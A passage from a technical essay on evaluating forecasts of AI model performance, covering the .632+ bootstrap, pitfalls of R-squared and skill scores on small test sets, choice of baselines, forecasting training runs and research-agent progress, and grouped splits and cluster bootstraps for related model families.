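and the training error gets the remaining 1 − w. Without overfitting, R is 0 and the result is the ordinary .632 estimate. For the method that memorises, γ is 50 per cent, R is 1 and w is 1, so the estimate is the correct 50 per cent.

The .632+ bootstrap's correction limits how bad a result can look. For AUC, the no-information value is 0.5, and the version that Geroldinger and colleagues used raises any lower AUC on the left-out data to 0.5. When the data are noise, this removes most of the estimates that would be too low but keeps those that are too high, so the distribution has a long upper tail. The .632+ bootstrap had some of the smallest typical errors in their simulations, but they point out that raising every result below 0.5 to 0.5 would make any other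 scheme look more precise too. It also discards the warning that a very low AUC provides.

A similar cap on squared error can hide real failure. For the ten-input regression on 38 models, γ averages about 1.25, because it is the variance of the scores plus the spread of the fitted forecasts. The method's true expected error is 1.37, so capping the left-out error at γ will usually make the estimate too low.

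*A comparison of machine learning methods for classification using simulation* found that bootstrap estimates, including .632+, were less biased than cross-validation but highly unstable even with about 50 training cases. With fewer cases, they often could not be computed because the resampled data were too unbalanced. If only 3 of 38 models are positives, about 4 per cent of bootstrap samples contain none of them. In one setting with 50 cases and a strong signal, Geroldinger and colleagues found that some combination of inputs perfectly separated the classes in more than a third of the bootstrap samples. Ordinary logistic regression has no finite coefficients for such samples.

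## R-squared and skill scores on very small test sets

The scoring formula can also make a sensible forecast look worse than guessing. R-squared compares a forecast's squared errors with those from always predicting a mean, and the usual formula uses the mean of the test scores, which nobody knows in advance. With hundreds of test cases, the test mean is close to the training mean, so it hardly matters which one is used, but with only eight test models, using the test mean can make a useful method's R-squared negative.

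For test models A to H in the running example, the training mean was 50 and the test mean was 51.5. The method's R-squared is 0.15 against the training mean and 0.12 against the test mean. Forecasting the training mean for every model should score zero, but it scores −0.03 against the test mean. According to scikit-learn's documentation for the standard Python function `sklearn.metrics.r2_score`, R-squared is not well defined for a single test case. With one case, the test mean equals that case's score, so the formula divides by zero.

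### The R-squared of a training mean

Suppose a method always forecasts the training mean. With leave-one-out on n models whose overall mean is ȳ, removing model j shifts the training mean to ȳ − (yⱼ − ȳ)/(n − 1), which is the cause of distributional bias. The forecast error for model j is therefore

(yⱼ − ȳ) × n/(n − 1).

Pooled R-squared adds up all the squared errors and divides by the sum of squared distances from ȳ. Every error is n/(n − 1) times the corresponding distance, so

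R² = 1 − (n/(n − 1))².

Žliobaitė and Tatti (2018), in *A note on adjusting R² for using with cross-validation*, proved that the training mean's R-squared depends only on the number of cases. It is −0.055 for 38 models, −0.23 for 10 and −0.44 for 6. Their correction subtracts the training mean's R-squared from the method's, then divides by one minus that same value. A method with a reported R-squared of −0.03 on 38 models has a corrected value of (−0.03 + 0.055)/1.055, or +0.02, so it did slightly better than the training mean.

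The result is much worse when an analyst calculates a separate R-squared for each small test set. Let the test set have m cases and the training set n, all independent draws from a normal distribution with variance σ². Let D be the difference between the test mean and the training mean, and S the sum of squared distances of the test scores from their own mean. The squared errors of the training mean add up to S + mD², so its R-squared is

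R² = 1 − (S + mD²)/S = −mD²/S.

This can never be positive. The variance of D is σ²(1/m + 1/n), so mD² has an expected value of σ²(1 + m/n). For normal data, S is independent of D, and the expected value of 1/S is 1/(σ²(m − 3)) if m is greater than 3. Multiplying the two gives

expected R² = −(1 + m/n)/(m − 3).

| Training/test models | Expected R² | Median R² | 5% of test sets fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
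| 19/19 | −0.125 | −0.05 | −0.49 |
| 30/8 | −0.25 | −0.09 | −1.01 |
| 34/4 | −1.12 | −0.22 | −3.77 |

The average is far below the median because a few test sets happen to contain very similar scores. S is then tiny, so even a small difference between the means produces a huge negative number. With two or three test cases, the expected value is minus infinity.

Real skill does not necessarily lift the average above zero. Suppose a perfect method explains a share p of the variance. Each of its errors is (1 − p) times the score's distance from the population mean, plus an unrelated remainder with variance p(1 − p)σ². The expected R-squared against the test mean then works out at

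1 − (1 − p)(m − 2 + 2p)/(m − 3).

If 5 per cent of the variance is predictable and there are eight test models, a perfect method gets an R-squared of −0.16 on average. With eight models, its average R-squared is positive only if more than 22 per cent of the variance is predictable.

### One unusual fold

Simmons (2026), in *Figuring Out Figure 1*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, traced a strongly negative R-squared to a single fold. A psychology paper had used 10-fold cross-validation to argue that ordinary regressions overstate how well they predict. Its data came from 15 labs that had repeated an experiment in which participants imagined having a ticket to a football game on a freezing day and rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to go. Half imagined they had paid for the ticket, and half imagined they had got it free. This was the regression's only input, so it had very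 little room to overfit. Yet the median R-squared fell from 0.051 on the data used for fitting to −0.128 in cross-validation, and the cross-validated R-squared for the 113 participants at Koç University in Istanbul was −0.881.

Two of the Koç folds had almost identical regressions, with estimated effects of paying of 1.15 and 1.19 points, but their R-squareds were 0.019 and −8.077. In the second fold, all 11 test participants gave ratings of 7 or more, and most gave a 9. Their mean was 8.73, compared with 6.91 in the training data. Because their ratings were so similar, the test mean fit them well, and the regression's squared error was about nine times as large. The other nine folds had an average R-squared of −0.08.

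When Simmons used three folds instead of ten, the R-squared for Koç University rose from −0.881 to 0.027, even though each regression was fitted to less data. The formula for the training mean gives a change in the same direction, with an expected R-squared of −0.14 for folds of 11 out of 113 cases and −0.04 for folds of a third of the sample. These expected values are rough, because ratings that pile up at 9 do not follow a bell curve.

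The prediction errors show little sign of overfitting. In 13 of the 15 samples, the root mean squared error was slightly smaller for new participants than for those used in fitting. The average absolute error was never more than 0.06 points larger for new participants, on a nine-point scale.

Software can also hide bad forecasts. The popular R package caret, used for cross-validation, calculates R-squared in each fold by squaring the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. The result is never negative, even when forecasts tend to rise as outcomes fall. An analyst who squared the correlation across pooled leave-one-out forecasts would give the training mean a perfect score of 1, because distributional bias makes that correlation −1.

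### Pooling and averaging

The psychology paper averaged ten R-squareds, one per fold. Pooling instead adds up the squared errors from all folds and divides once. The two methods give the same mean squared error if the folds are of equal size. They give different R-squareds because each fold has its own denominator, and a fold whose scores are close together has a small one, so it can dominate the average. When Simmons pooled, the lowest of the 15 values rose from −0.881 to −0.151 and the median from −0.128 to −0.031. Part of the remaining shortfall below zero comes from comparing predictions with a mean that includes the test cases. In a sample of 113, predicting the training mean gives a pooled 10-fold R-squared of about −0.02.

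With 38 models and 5-fold cross-validation, predicting the training mean gives an expected R-squared of −0.27 if the analyst averages R-squared over folds, and −0.06 if the analyst pools the predictions from all folds and computes R-squared once. With ten folds, the pooled value is still −0.06, but the average has no finite expected value because some folds contain only three models.

*The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) compares three estimates of R² on simulated datasets of 20 to 100 cases. The pooled estimate was unbiased and varied little. The second estimate, an average over folds with the test mean as baseline, varied widely and was far too low in small samples, with some bias remaining at 100 cases. The third also averaged over folds but estimated the baseline's error from the variance of the training scores. It was stable but still too low when the signal was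 weak. With 30 models in the training set, predicting the training mean would score −0.07 on average by this third measure, rather than 0, because dividing by a noisy variance inflates the average ratio.

Using the training mean as the baseline removes the problem. For each fold, the analyst calculates the mean of the training scores and adds up its squared errors on the test cases:

R² = 1 − (sum of the method's squared errors)/(sum of the training means' squared errors),

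with both sums running over all folds. The training mean then scores exactly zero on every dataset. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used this version to predict 484 outcomes for 15-year-olds and their families from data collected up to age 9. The median R-squared was 0.03, and 31 per cent of the outcomes were at or below zero. A zero in that study means that the chosen method did no better than a forecast anyone could have made in advance.

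Pooling forecasts across folds is the right choice for R-squared but often not for AUC, because distributional bias distorts the ranking of forecasts from different fits. Baygin and colleagues recommend reporting the spread across folds alongside a pooled result to show how sensitive the result is to the split.

A correctly calculated R-squared can still be very uncertain. Hawinkel and colleagues predicted traits of 62 rapeseed plants from the activity of 5,000 genes. The R-squared was 0.72 for the width of one leaf, with a standard error of 0.07, but 0.19 for the number of leaves, with a standard error of 0.25. Sixty-two plants were enough to show that leaf width was predictable, but too few to tell whether the number of leaves was.

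### Mean, last value or trend

The training mean is a reasonable baseline when scores vary around a stable level. Scores on AI benchmarks usually rise, so the mean of past scores is too low and almost any forecast beats it. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), repeating the most recent score reduced the average absolute error by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones, compared with the mean of all earlier scores. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the reduction was 45.1 per cent, so a forecaster who copied the last score would have a skill score of 0.45 against the mean.

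Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises by 3 points a quarter, each measurement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 points, and we have ten quarters of data. Each baseline's expected squared error is the square of its systematic error plus the variance due to noise. For a baseline that predicts next quarter's score will equal the last one, this is 3² + 2 × 4² = 41, because both scores are noisy. A fitted trend line has no systematic error while growth continues at the same rate, but noise in the data causes error in its estimated slope.

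| Baseline | Squared error, one quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead | Four quarters ahead if growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of past scores | 290 | 668 | 200 |
| Last value | 41 | 176 | 32 |
| Trend line | 23 | 32 | 176 |

A method with an expected squared error of 30 one quarter ahead has a skill score of 0.90 against the mean, 0.27 against the last value and −0.28 against the trend line. Readers given only the 0.90 would not learn that the method forecasts worse than the trend line. But the trend line is not always the hardest baseline to beat. If growth stops just after the last measurement, the errors of the last value and the trend line four quarters ahead almost exactly swap. Nobody knows in advance whether growth will stop, so evaluators should report skill scores against both baselines.

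Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, considers the long-run average, the last value and a mixture of the two as baselines for weather forecasts. If scores have no trend, the last value has a squared error of 2(1 − r) times the variance, where r is the correlation between successive scores, so it beats the long-run average only when r is above 0.5. The best mixture has an error of (1 − r²) times the variance. At r = 0.5, a method with an error of 0.8 times the variance has a skill score of 0.2 against either simple baseline and −0.07 against the mixture. Mittermaier (2007), in *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill*, found that the last value is a stricter baseline than random chance.

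Methods can keep the same ranking when the baseline changes. On *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which tests time-series forecasts that account for planned interventions, every model's overall skill score was much lower against linear regression than against the last value, but the order of the models stayed the same. On a single test set, the order always stays the same because the skill score divides every method's error by the same baseline error. The order can change when evaluators average skill scores over many series, because changing the baseline changes the weight of each series.

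A method's measured skill depends heavily on the baseline. Cantrell and colleagues trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and compared the best one with a regression on one input. They defined skill as the difference between the two R-squareds, and the median skill was 0.01. Skill was much higher for height at age 15, at 0.29, because the best model had an R-squared of 0.62 and the regression, which used only the child's sex, had 0.33. When they added an obvious second input, the child's height percentile at age 9, the regression also reached 0.62 and the apparent skill disappeared.

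Release date is an obvious input for forecasting AI benchmark scores. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, a language model's estimates explained 50 to 89 per cent of the true differences in accuracy between systems on seven benchmarks released before the model's training cutoff. On eight benchmarks released after the cutoff, the model's estimates without sample questions ranked the systems little better than their release dates did.

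In trial runs of a forecasting competition, the same method had a Brier score of about 0.20 before the first graded answer, about a fifth lower than the 0.25 from guessing 50 per cent. A constant forecast of 72 per cent would do equally well if the systems answered 72 per cent of the questions correctly. A forecaster does not know that rate before seeing any answers, so guessing 50 per cent is a fair baseline for the whole task. But beating it does not show whether the method distinguishes easy questions from hard ones or has only estimated the overall rate.

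A raw error also doesn't show whether a method beats a simple baseline. In the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, the best method predicted the benchmark scores of leading models with an overall RMSE of 8.2 percentage points. If repeating the last leading score had an RMSE of 12 points, the method's skill score in squared error would be 0.53. If that baseline had an RMSE of 8 points, the skill score would be −0.05.

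Some evaluators deliberately use the test mean as a baseline. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) asks language models to predict benchmark scores from written descriptions, with no training set to calculate a mean from. It includes the mean test score as a baseline, labeled an oracle. A forecaster that beats this baseline has passed a harder test than necessary, but failing to beat it is weak evidence against a forecaster when the test set is small.

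### Forecasting training runs

Developers want to know early whether a training run is worth finishing. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Tea Leaves from 682 public training runs of language models. It has 150 runs each of pretraining (learning to predict text), fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward), plus 232 community runs from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A forecaster sees the first 20 per cent of a run's curve, along with the settings, a description and some of the code, and predicts the curve at eight later points.

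Losses and rewards have different units, so Zhao and colleagues score every run against its own last value:

1. Calculate the forecast's mean absolute error over the eight points.
2. Divide it by the error of repeating the last observed value.
3. Take the geometric mean of these ratios over the runs in each group, where a group is one type of training from one source, and then over the groups.
4. Subtract the result from 1 to get the skill score.

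The worked example compares a forecast with a baseline that predicts the last observed value. On the first run, the forecast's error is 0.05 and the baseline's is 0.20, a ratio of 0.25. On the second, the errors are 0.30 and 0.20, a ratio of 1.5. The geometric mean of the ratios is √(0.25 × 1.5) = 0.61, so the skill score is 0.39. Summing the errors first gives 0.35 for the forecast and 0.40 for the baseline, and a skill score of 0.125. The geometric mean prevents runs with large errors from dominating, and halving the error on one run cancels out doubling it on another, but a positive score does not guarantee that the forecast's total error is smaller than the baseline's.

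The geometric mean also makes it easy to change the baseline, because dividing one method's overall ratio by another's gives the skill of the first against the second. The table uses LC-PFN as the baseline in this way. LC-PFN is a neural network trained on artificial learning curves that takes only the numbers as input, and it was the best curve fitter in the main comparison. The converted figures are approximate because each language model is scored only on the runs for which it gave a valid answer.

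| Forecaster | Loss curves, against last value | Loss curves, against LC-PFN | Rewards, against last value | Rewards, against LC-PFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Power-law curve | 0.44 | −0.49 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

The language models seem to be much better at forecasting losses than rewards when the baseline is a forecast that repeats the last value. Losses in pretraining and fine-tuning mostly fall smoothly, so this baseline is poor and even a simple power-law curve has a skill of 0.44. Rewards are noisy, which makes the last value hard to beat. But the language models' advantage is larger on rewards when the baseline is LC-PFN. On the same runs, Claude Opus 5 led LC-PFN by 0.29 on rewards (95 per cent interval 0.18 to 0.41) and by 0.03 on pretraining losses (95 per cent interval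 −0.03 to 0.11).

Skill in forecasting rewards also varied widely between language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.15 because it predicted that rewards would keep improving, although it did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning losses. On the community runs, whose records are often sparse and noisy, Claude Opus 5 fell to 0.31 and LC-PFN to 0.07.

A skill score that divides by the error of the last-value baseline is undefined when that error is zero. This happened in 17 of the 150 reinforcement-learning runs, where the recorded series never moved from its last observed value. Zhao and colleagues left these runs out of the score for every method, so the skill scores for rewards exclude the runs that the baseline predicted perfectly and cover only those in which the series changed.

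### Single runs of research agents

Zhao and colleagues also tried to forecast the progress of AI agents that carry out research tasks. An agent repeatedly edits and tests a solution, and its progress curve shows the best score so far. The curve rises in steps, with long flat stretches between them. The forecasters saw 5 to 20 per cent of a single run and predicted the rest.

No forecaster reliably did better than predicting the last observed value. Across eight sources with 47 test tasks, the total skill score was −0.11 for GPT-5.6 Sol (95 per cent interval −0.45 to 0.17), −0.05 for Claude Opus 5 (−0.26 to 0.14) and −0.08 for LC-PFN (−0.21 to 0.06). The language models made these forecasts from the curve alone. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full description and settings raised its error by 27 per cent.

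These totals conceal large differences between sources:

| Source | Test tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRSI Index | 3 | −0.33 | −0.42 |
| Evo-LLM trajectories | 2 | −0.65 | −0.54 |
| Autoresearch Bench | 5 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Solo-vs-forum | 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| EvoTrace | 5 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| Gome traces | 11 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| OpenEvolve case study | 2 | −0.88 | −0.07 |
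| AlgoTune | 16 | −0.89 | −0.93 |
| Total | 47 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Total without Gome | 36 | −0.22 | −0.15 |
| Total without AlgoTune | 31 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

It makes sense to leave out Gome because its progress axis counts steps within a finished run, so nobody could have known during the run when 20 per cent had passed. Without Gome, the totals of the two language models fall to −0.22 and −0.15. Leaving out AlgoTune instead raises them to −0.03 and +0.04, which changes the sign for Claude Opus 5. All four totals lie within the original 95 per cent intervals, so their signs mean little.

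Each source counts equally, so the two OpenEvolve tasks influence the total as much as the 16 AlgoTune tasks, even though the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenEvolve runs from −8.3 to 0.62. Weighting the sources by their number of tasks would make the total about −0.09 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.10 for Claude Opus 5.

The totals also leave out every forecast for a run in which the best score never improved again, because repeating the last value then gives zero error. Each language model made more than 100 such forecasts, counting some from smaller sources outside the totals. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted a noticeable improvement in 81 per cent of them and Claude Opus 5 in 85 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for LC-PFN. A score that included these forecasts, such as total error after putting all tasks on a common scale, would make the language models look worse relative to repeating the last value.

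Forecasts improved when the models saw the first 20 per cent of every run on a task and predicted the median result. GPT-5.6 Sol then had a skill of 0.33 against the current median and Claude Opus 5 had 0.34, with both intervals above zero. But a statistical baseline that extrapolates from the ranked scores of the same runs also reached 0.33, so the language models had almost no skill relative to it. They were better than the baseline and the other methods at ranking tasks by how much improvement remained. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual gains was about 0.7, compared with 0.37 for the baseline and 0.54 for the best other method.

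## Related models, overlapping tasks and the order of time

Random splitting assumes that the held-out models resemble the models the method will later have to predict, and that their scores are independent of the training scores. AI models rarely satisfy either assumption. Developers release models in families that share a design and much of their training data but differ in size. Evaluators run many models on the same tasks, so one odd task shifts many scores. New models are usually stronger than old ones, partly because their developers use techniques that did not exist a year earlier.

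Suppose 60 of the 100 units of variance in the running example lie between families and 40 within them, so the scores of two models from the same family have a correlation of 0.6. A method forecasts each model's score as the average of its siblings' scores. With three siblings in the training set, the expected squared error is 40 × (1 + 1/3) = 53.3, which is an R-squared of 0.47. The first model of a new family has no siblings, so the method can only forecast the overall mean, and its R-squared is about zero. If every family had four members, leave-one-out would give an R-squared of 0.47, which is correct for the fourth member of a known family but far too high for the first member of a new one.

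### Effective sample size

Related models also carry less information than independent ones. Suppose n models fall into equal families of g. Each score has variance σ², two scores in the same family have correlation r, and scores in different families are unrelated. The variance of the sum of all scores is made up of n variances of σ² and n(g − 1) covariances of rσ², because each model has g − 1 siblings. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

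Var = (σ²/n) × (1 + (g − 1)r).

The average of m independent scores has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

m = n/(1 + (g − 1)r).

For 38 models in families averaging 3.8 models each, with r = 0.6, the effective sample size is 38/2.68, or about 14. The denominator is the same design effect that applies to grouped benchmark items.

Sometimes all the cases are related, not just those within a family. If every lab adopts a better training technique after a forecast, all the new models tend to beat their forecasts together. The whole collection is then one group, and the formula with g = n can be rearranged as

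m = 1/(r + (1 − r)/n).

As the number of models n grows, the second term in the denominator approaches zero and the equivalent number of independent models m approaches 1/r from below. If the common correlation r is 0.1, no number of models can provide more information than 10 independent ones.

| Correlation r | 38 models, families of 3.8 | 38 models, all equally related | Unlimited models, all equally related |
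|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.7 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 20.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 14.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 10.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Unequal family sizes reduce the effective sample size further. The formula still holds if g is replaced by the sum of the squared family sizes divided by n. Ten families with 12, 8, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 members also total 38 models, but this weighted size is 7.0 instead of 3.8. With r = 0.6, the effective sample size falls from 14 to about 8, because the largest family supplies almost a third of the data.

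The relevant correlation depends on what the analyst averages. If forecast errors follow a bell curve around zero and have a correlation of 0.6 within families, their squares have a correlation of 0.6², or 0.36. The 38 models then provide as much information as about 19 independent ones for estimating mean squared error, but only about 14 for estimating whether forecasts are too high or too low on average.

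### What the split did to the BIG-bench result

In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice of split matters. They collected 56,143 records from BIG-bench, a large set of language tasks contributed by researchers. Each record lists a model's family and size, the task, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and a score. The records cover 313 tasks and 51 models, but only six families, all released between 2020 and 2022. The models are now obsolete, but the same problem arises with current ones.

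One study compared several prediction methods on five kinds of split. The table shows a small neural network, a method that combines many decision trees, and a baseline that adds a model effect to a task effect.

| Records that the split keeps together | Network R² | Trees R² | Baseline R² | Network RMSE, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.707 | 5.0 |
| Same family, size and task | 0.925 | 0.910 | 0.706 | 6.2 |
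| Same family, task and number of examples | 0.939 | 0.923 | 0.658 | 5.6 |
| Same family and task | 0.892 | 0.821 | 0.654 | 7.4 |
| A block of families and tasks | 0.860 | 0.771 | 0.623 | 8.4 |

With a fully random split, the network can predict a model's score on a task with two worked examples from the same model's scores with one example and with three. Keeping all records with the same family, size and task on one side of the split prevents this, but the training set still contains larger and smaller models from the same family on that task. Grouping by family, task and number of examples holds out all the sizes at once, so the network has to rely on scores with other numbers of examples. Grouping by family and task means the network has to combine what it learned about the family from other tasks with what it learned about the task from other families.

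For the hardest split, Ye and colleagues divided the families into three sets and the tasks into three sets, then held out one of the nine resulting blocks at a time. This imitates the situation of a developer who tests a new family on some tasks and wants to predict the rest. Each family and task in the held-out block still appears in the training set in other combinations. Three of the six families are also variants of one Google family, BIG-G. If each set contains two families, at least one BIG-G variant always stays in the training set.

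When R-squared falls from 0.951 to 0.860, the unexplained share of the variance nearly triples, from 4.9 to 14.0 per cent. Both R-squared values also include the large, easily predicted differences between easy and hard tasks. The network's skill score, measured against the baseline that adds a model effect to a task effect, falls from about 0.83 to 0.63. Within a single task, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores falls from 0.82 to 0.62.

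The network and the trees tied at 0.951 on the random split, but the network led by 0.09 when whole blocks were missing. An analyst who compared them only on random splits could have chosen the trees and got much worse predictions for a new family.

Ye and colleagues describe most of their work as interpolation, but they also tried to predict the performance of models larger than any in the training set. When they held out the largest GPT-3 model, the network's R-squared was 0.70. For the largest PaLM model, it was 0.15, with an RMSE of 27 points. When they used a tenth of the PaLM test records to choose the network's settings, but not to train it, the R-squared rose to 0.57. An evaluator therefore has to keep the test data out of tuning as well as training.

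Having many records does not make up for having few families. With J equal-sized families, the effective sample size is always less than J/r, where r is the correlation between errors within a family, however many records each family contributes. If r were only 0.05, the effective sample size for six families would stay below 6/0.05 = 120. The shared tasks would lower it further. In another part of their study, Ye and colleagues averaged results over 30 splits, using every ordered pair of families as the tuning and test sets. Each family is the test set in five splits, so the 30 results still come from only six test families.

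### Predicting a full benchmark from 50 items

Developers can save money by running a new model on a small part of a benchmark and predicting its score on the whole benchmark. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 ways of doing this on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark. The methods could use complete results for some models (the sources), but results on at most 50 items for each of the others (the targets).

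They first drew 75 per cent of the models at random as sources. Then, to imitate the situation at the frontier, they used the weakest half of the models as sources and the strongest 30 per cent as targets. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points.

| Method | Random split | Weak sources, strong targets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
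| Regression on 50 random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 such regressions | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| GP-IRT, based on item difficulty | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW, a corrected average | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Averaged over the benchmarks, the best regression's error was 42 per cent lower than the plain average's on the random split and 185 per cent higher on the frontier split. The frontier split also leaves fewer source models, but this is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of items from 50 to 200, the plain average's frontier error fell from 4.6 to 2.0 points, while the ordinary regression's fell only from 13.6 to 11.1. Most of the regression's error is therefore bias from having learned on weaker models.

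AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) mostly avoids this bias by using its predictions only to correct for the choice of items. For each target model, it fits a regression on the 50 items to predict whether the model will answer an item correctly from how the source models did on it. It then compares the predictions for the 50 items with those for the items the target has not seen. With n sampled items out of N, the estimate is

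sample average + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for unseen items − average prediction for sampled items).

Suppose a model scores 62 per cent on 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items. The regression predicts 58 per cent on those items and 55 per cent on the rest, which suggests the sample was slightly too easy. The estimate is 62 + 0.95 × (55 − 58) = 59.2 per cent. If the source models don't help predict the target, the two predictions should be about the same and the estimate stays close to the plain average. At the frontier, AIPW still beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but by only 13 per cent on average, compared with 30 per cent on the random split.

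Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each target was to the sources, using the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, corrected for chance. Two models with 80 and 70 per cent accuracy would agree on 62 per cent of items if their mistakes were unrelated. If they agree on 81 per cent, their similarity is (81 − 62)/(100 − 62) = 0.5. Nearly every method except the plain average had larger errors on targets that were less similar to the sources. A random split gives most targets similar sources, so it tests these methods under the conditions where they work best.

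### Cutoffs by training compute

Researchers can imitate progress over time by fitting a forecasting method to small models and testing it on large ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this with 77 public models from 21 families. They summarised each model's standard benchmark scores in three numbers, which captured about 97 per cent of the variation, and used an S-shaped curve to predict the score on a harder task from those numbers. They fitted the curve to the 47 models that took no more computing power to train than Llama-2-7B and tested it on the other 30. The three numbers generally gave better predictions than training compute or model size.

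This split tests whether a pattern continues to stronger models, but it does not keep model families separate. By a count of the model list, 17 of the 30 test models have a smaller sibling in the training set. For example, Llama-2-70B is in the test set and Llama-2-7B is in the training set. Four more test models are CodeLlama models, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code. The split doesn't follow release dates either. The largest BLOOM model, from 2022, is in the test set, while small Qwen1.5 models from 2024 are in the training set.

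The cutoff can affect how hard the test is. On arithmetic tasks, many models below the usual cutoff already had nearly perfect scores, which made the prediction trivial, so Ruan and colleagues lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value. They then tried cutoffs that put between 5 and 60 per cent of the models in the test set, and added up the error over that range. On tasks where ability seems to appear suddenly, predictions from the three capability numbers had a much lower total error than predictions from compute or size in seven of eight comparisons. Their main result is therefore unlikely to depend on a convenient cutoff.

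The developers of GPT-4 and Claude 2 had not published the models' compute, so for the agent benchmarks the top 10 per cent of models by score were held out instead. The held-out set contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 models on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other, far too few to estimate a typical error.

Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 new models from eight families, including Llama-3.1-405B. This was their strongest test because the models did not exist when they fitted the formulas, so nobody could have adjusted the formulas to match the results. The predictions held up reasonably well, although they were somewhat off for school mathematics with plain prompts. But the formulas need a new model's scores on the standard benchmarks as inputs, so they can predict its other results only after its release and can't forecast what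 next year's models will do.

### Holding out whole families

A grouped split puts all the models in a family in either the training set or the test set. In leave-one-family-out cross-validation, the researcher holds out each family in turn, fits the method to the others and pools the errors. This estimates how well the method predicts a new family, provided the families are drawn widely enough. Families that share a base model or were trained on each other's outputs belong in one group.

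Grouping also affects the variance of the error estimate. The table uses forecast errors with a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.6 within families of about four. It leaves out the small extra error from estimating the training mean.

| Test models | SD of the mean squared error if all models were independent | SD with related models |
|---|---|---|
| 8 chosen at random | 50 | 55 |
| Two whole families of 4 | 50 | 72 |
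| 28 newest, expanding window | 27 | 38 |
| All 38, each held out once | 23 | 33 |

A single grouped split is much less precise than a single random split, because eight models from two families provide little information about other families. When each model is tested once, the standard deviation is about 33 whether the researcher holds out single models or whole families. The models are related in both cases, so an error bar of 23 is too small for either. For flexible methods, grouping can add further variance, because removing a family changes the training set more than removing one model does.

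Grouped splits also leave less data for fitting when both models and tasks must be new. If a researcher divides the families into three sets and the tasks into three sets, as Ye and colleagues did, each block of one family set and one task set contains about a ninth of the records. To test on only new families and new tasks, the researcher must also drop every training record that shares a family or a task with the block. This leaves four-ninths of the records for training, compared with eight-ninths when the researcher holds out just the block. The method also needs inputs that describe new families and tasks, such as training compute or the text of the questions, because it can't learn separate effects for families or tasks missing from its training data.

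### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap turns the errors from a grouped split into an error bar by resampling families instead of models:

1. Calculate the forecast error for every model while its whole family is held out.
2. Draw as many families as there are in the data, with replacement, and take all the models in each.
3. Calculate the average error over the models drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and use the standard deviation of the averages as the standard error.

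Suppose a method's advantage over the baseline, in squared error, averages 24, 15, 6, 3, −6 and −12 units in six equally large families. The overall advantage is 5 units, and the cluster bootstrap gives a standard error of 4.9. This is slightly too small, because with J equal families the bootstrap variance is on average (J − 1)/J of the correct value. The corrected standard error is 5.4. Because the spread is estimated from only six numbers, the interval should use the t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. The resulting 95 per cent interval runs from −9 to 19, so the data do not settle whether the method is better than the baseline.

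Such an interval is less reliable when there are few families. If family averages follow a bell curve, the estimated standard error is typically off by about 24 per cent with ten families and 32 per cent with six. Six families allow only 462 different bootstrap samples, and three allow ten. Qiu's intervals from resampling whole code repositories were far too narrow because there were too few repositories.

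These steps leave out the variation that comes from different training data, because the bootstrap reuses errors from already fitted methods. To include it, the researcher has to repeat the whole cross-validation on each bootstrap sample. If a family is drawn twice, both copies have to stay in the same fold. Otherwise, the method trains on copies of its own test cases and its error looks far too low.

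### Few dates, few tests

Backtests respect the order of time, but they bring back the problem of correlated errors. Even with an expanding window, one surprise can affect every model tested after the same date. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, testing the eight newest models is equivalent to 8/(1 + 7 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent tests of whether the forecasts run too high or too low. Even an unlimited number of models after that date would be equivalent to only 2 independent tests, and three separate dates would give fewer than 6.

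Adding forecast dates helps less than it seems to when the forecasts overlap. With three years of monthly data, a method that forecasts one year ahead can make forecasts at 25 monthly dates. If each month adds an independent surprise, two forecasts made a month apart share 11 of their 12 surprises. For estimating the average error, the 25 forecasts are only as informative as about 2.5 independent ones. Three forecasts that don't overlap would be slightly more informative, because the 25 overlapping forecasts give too much weight to the middle year. For estimating the mean squared error, the 25 are as informative as about 3.5 independent forecasts.

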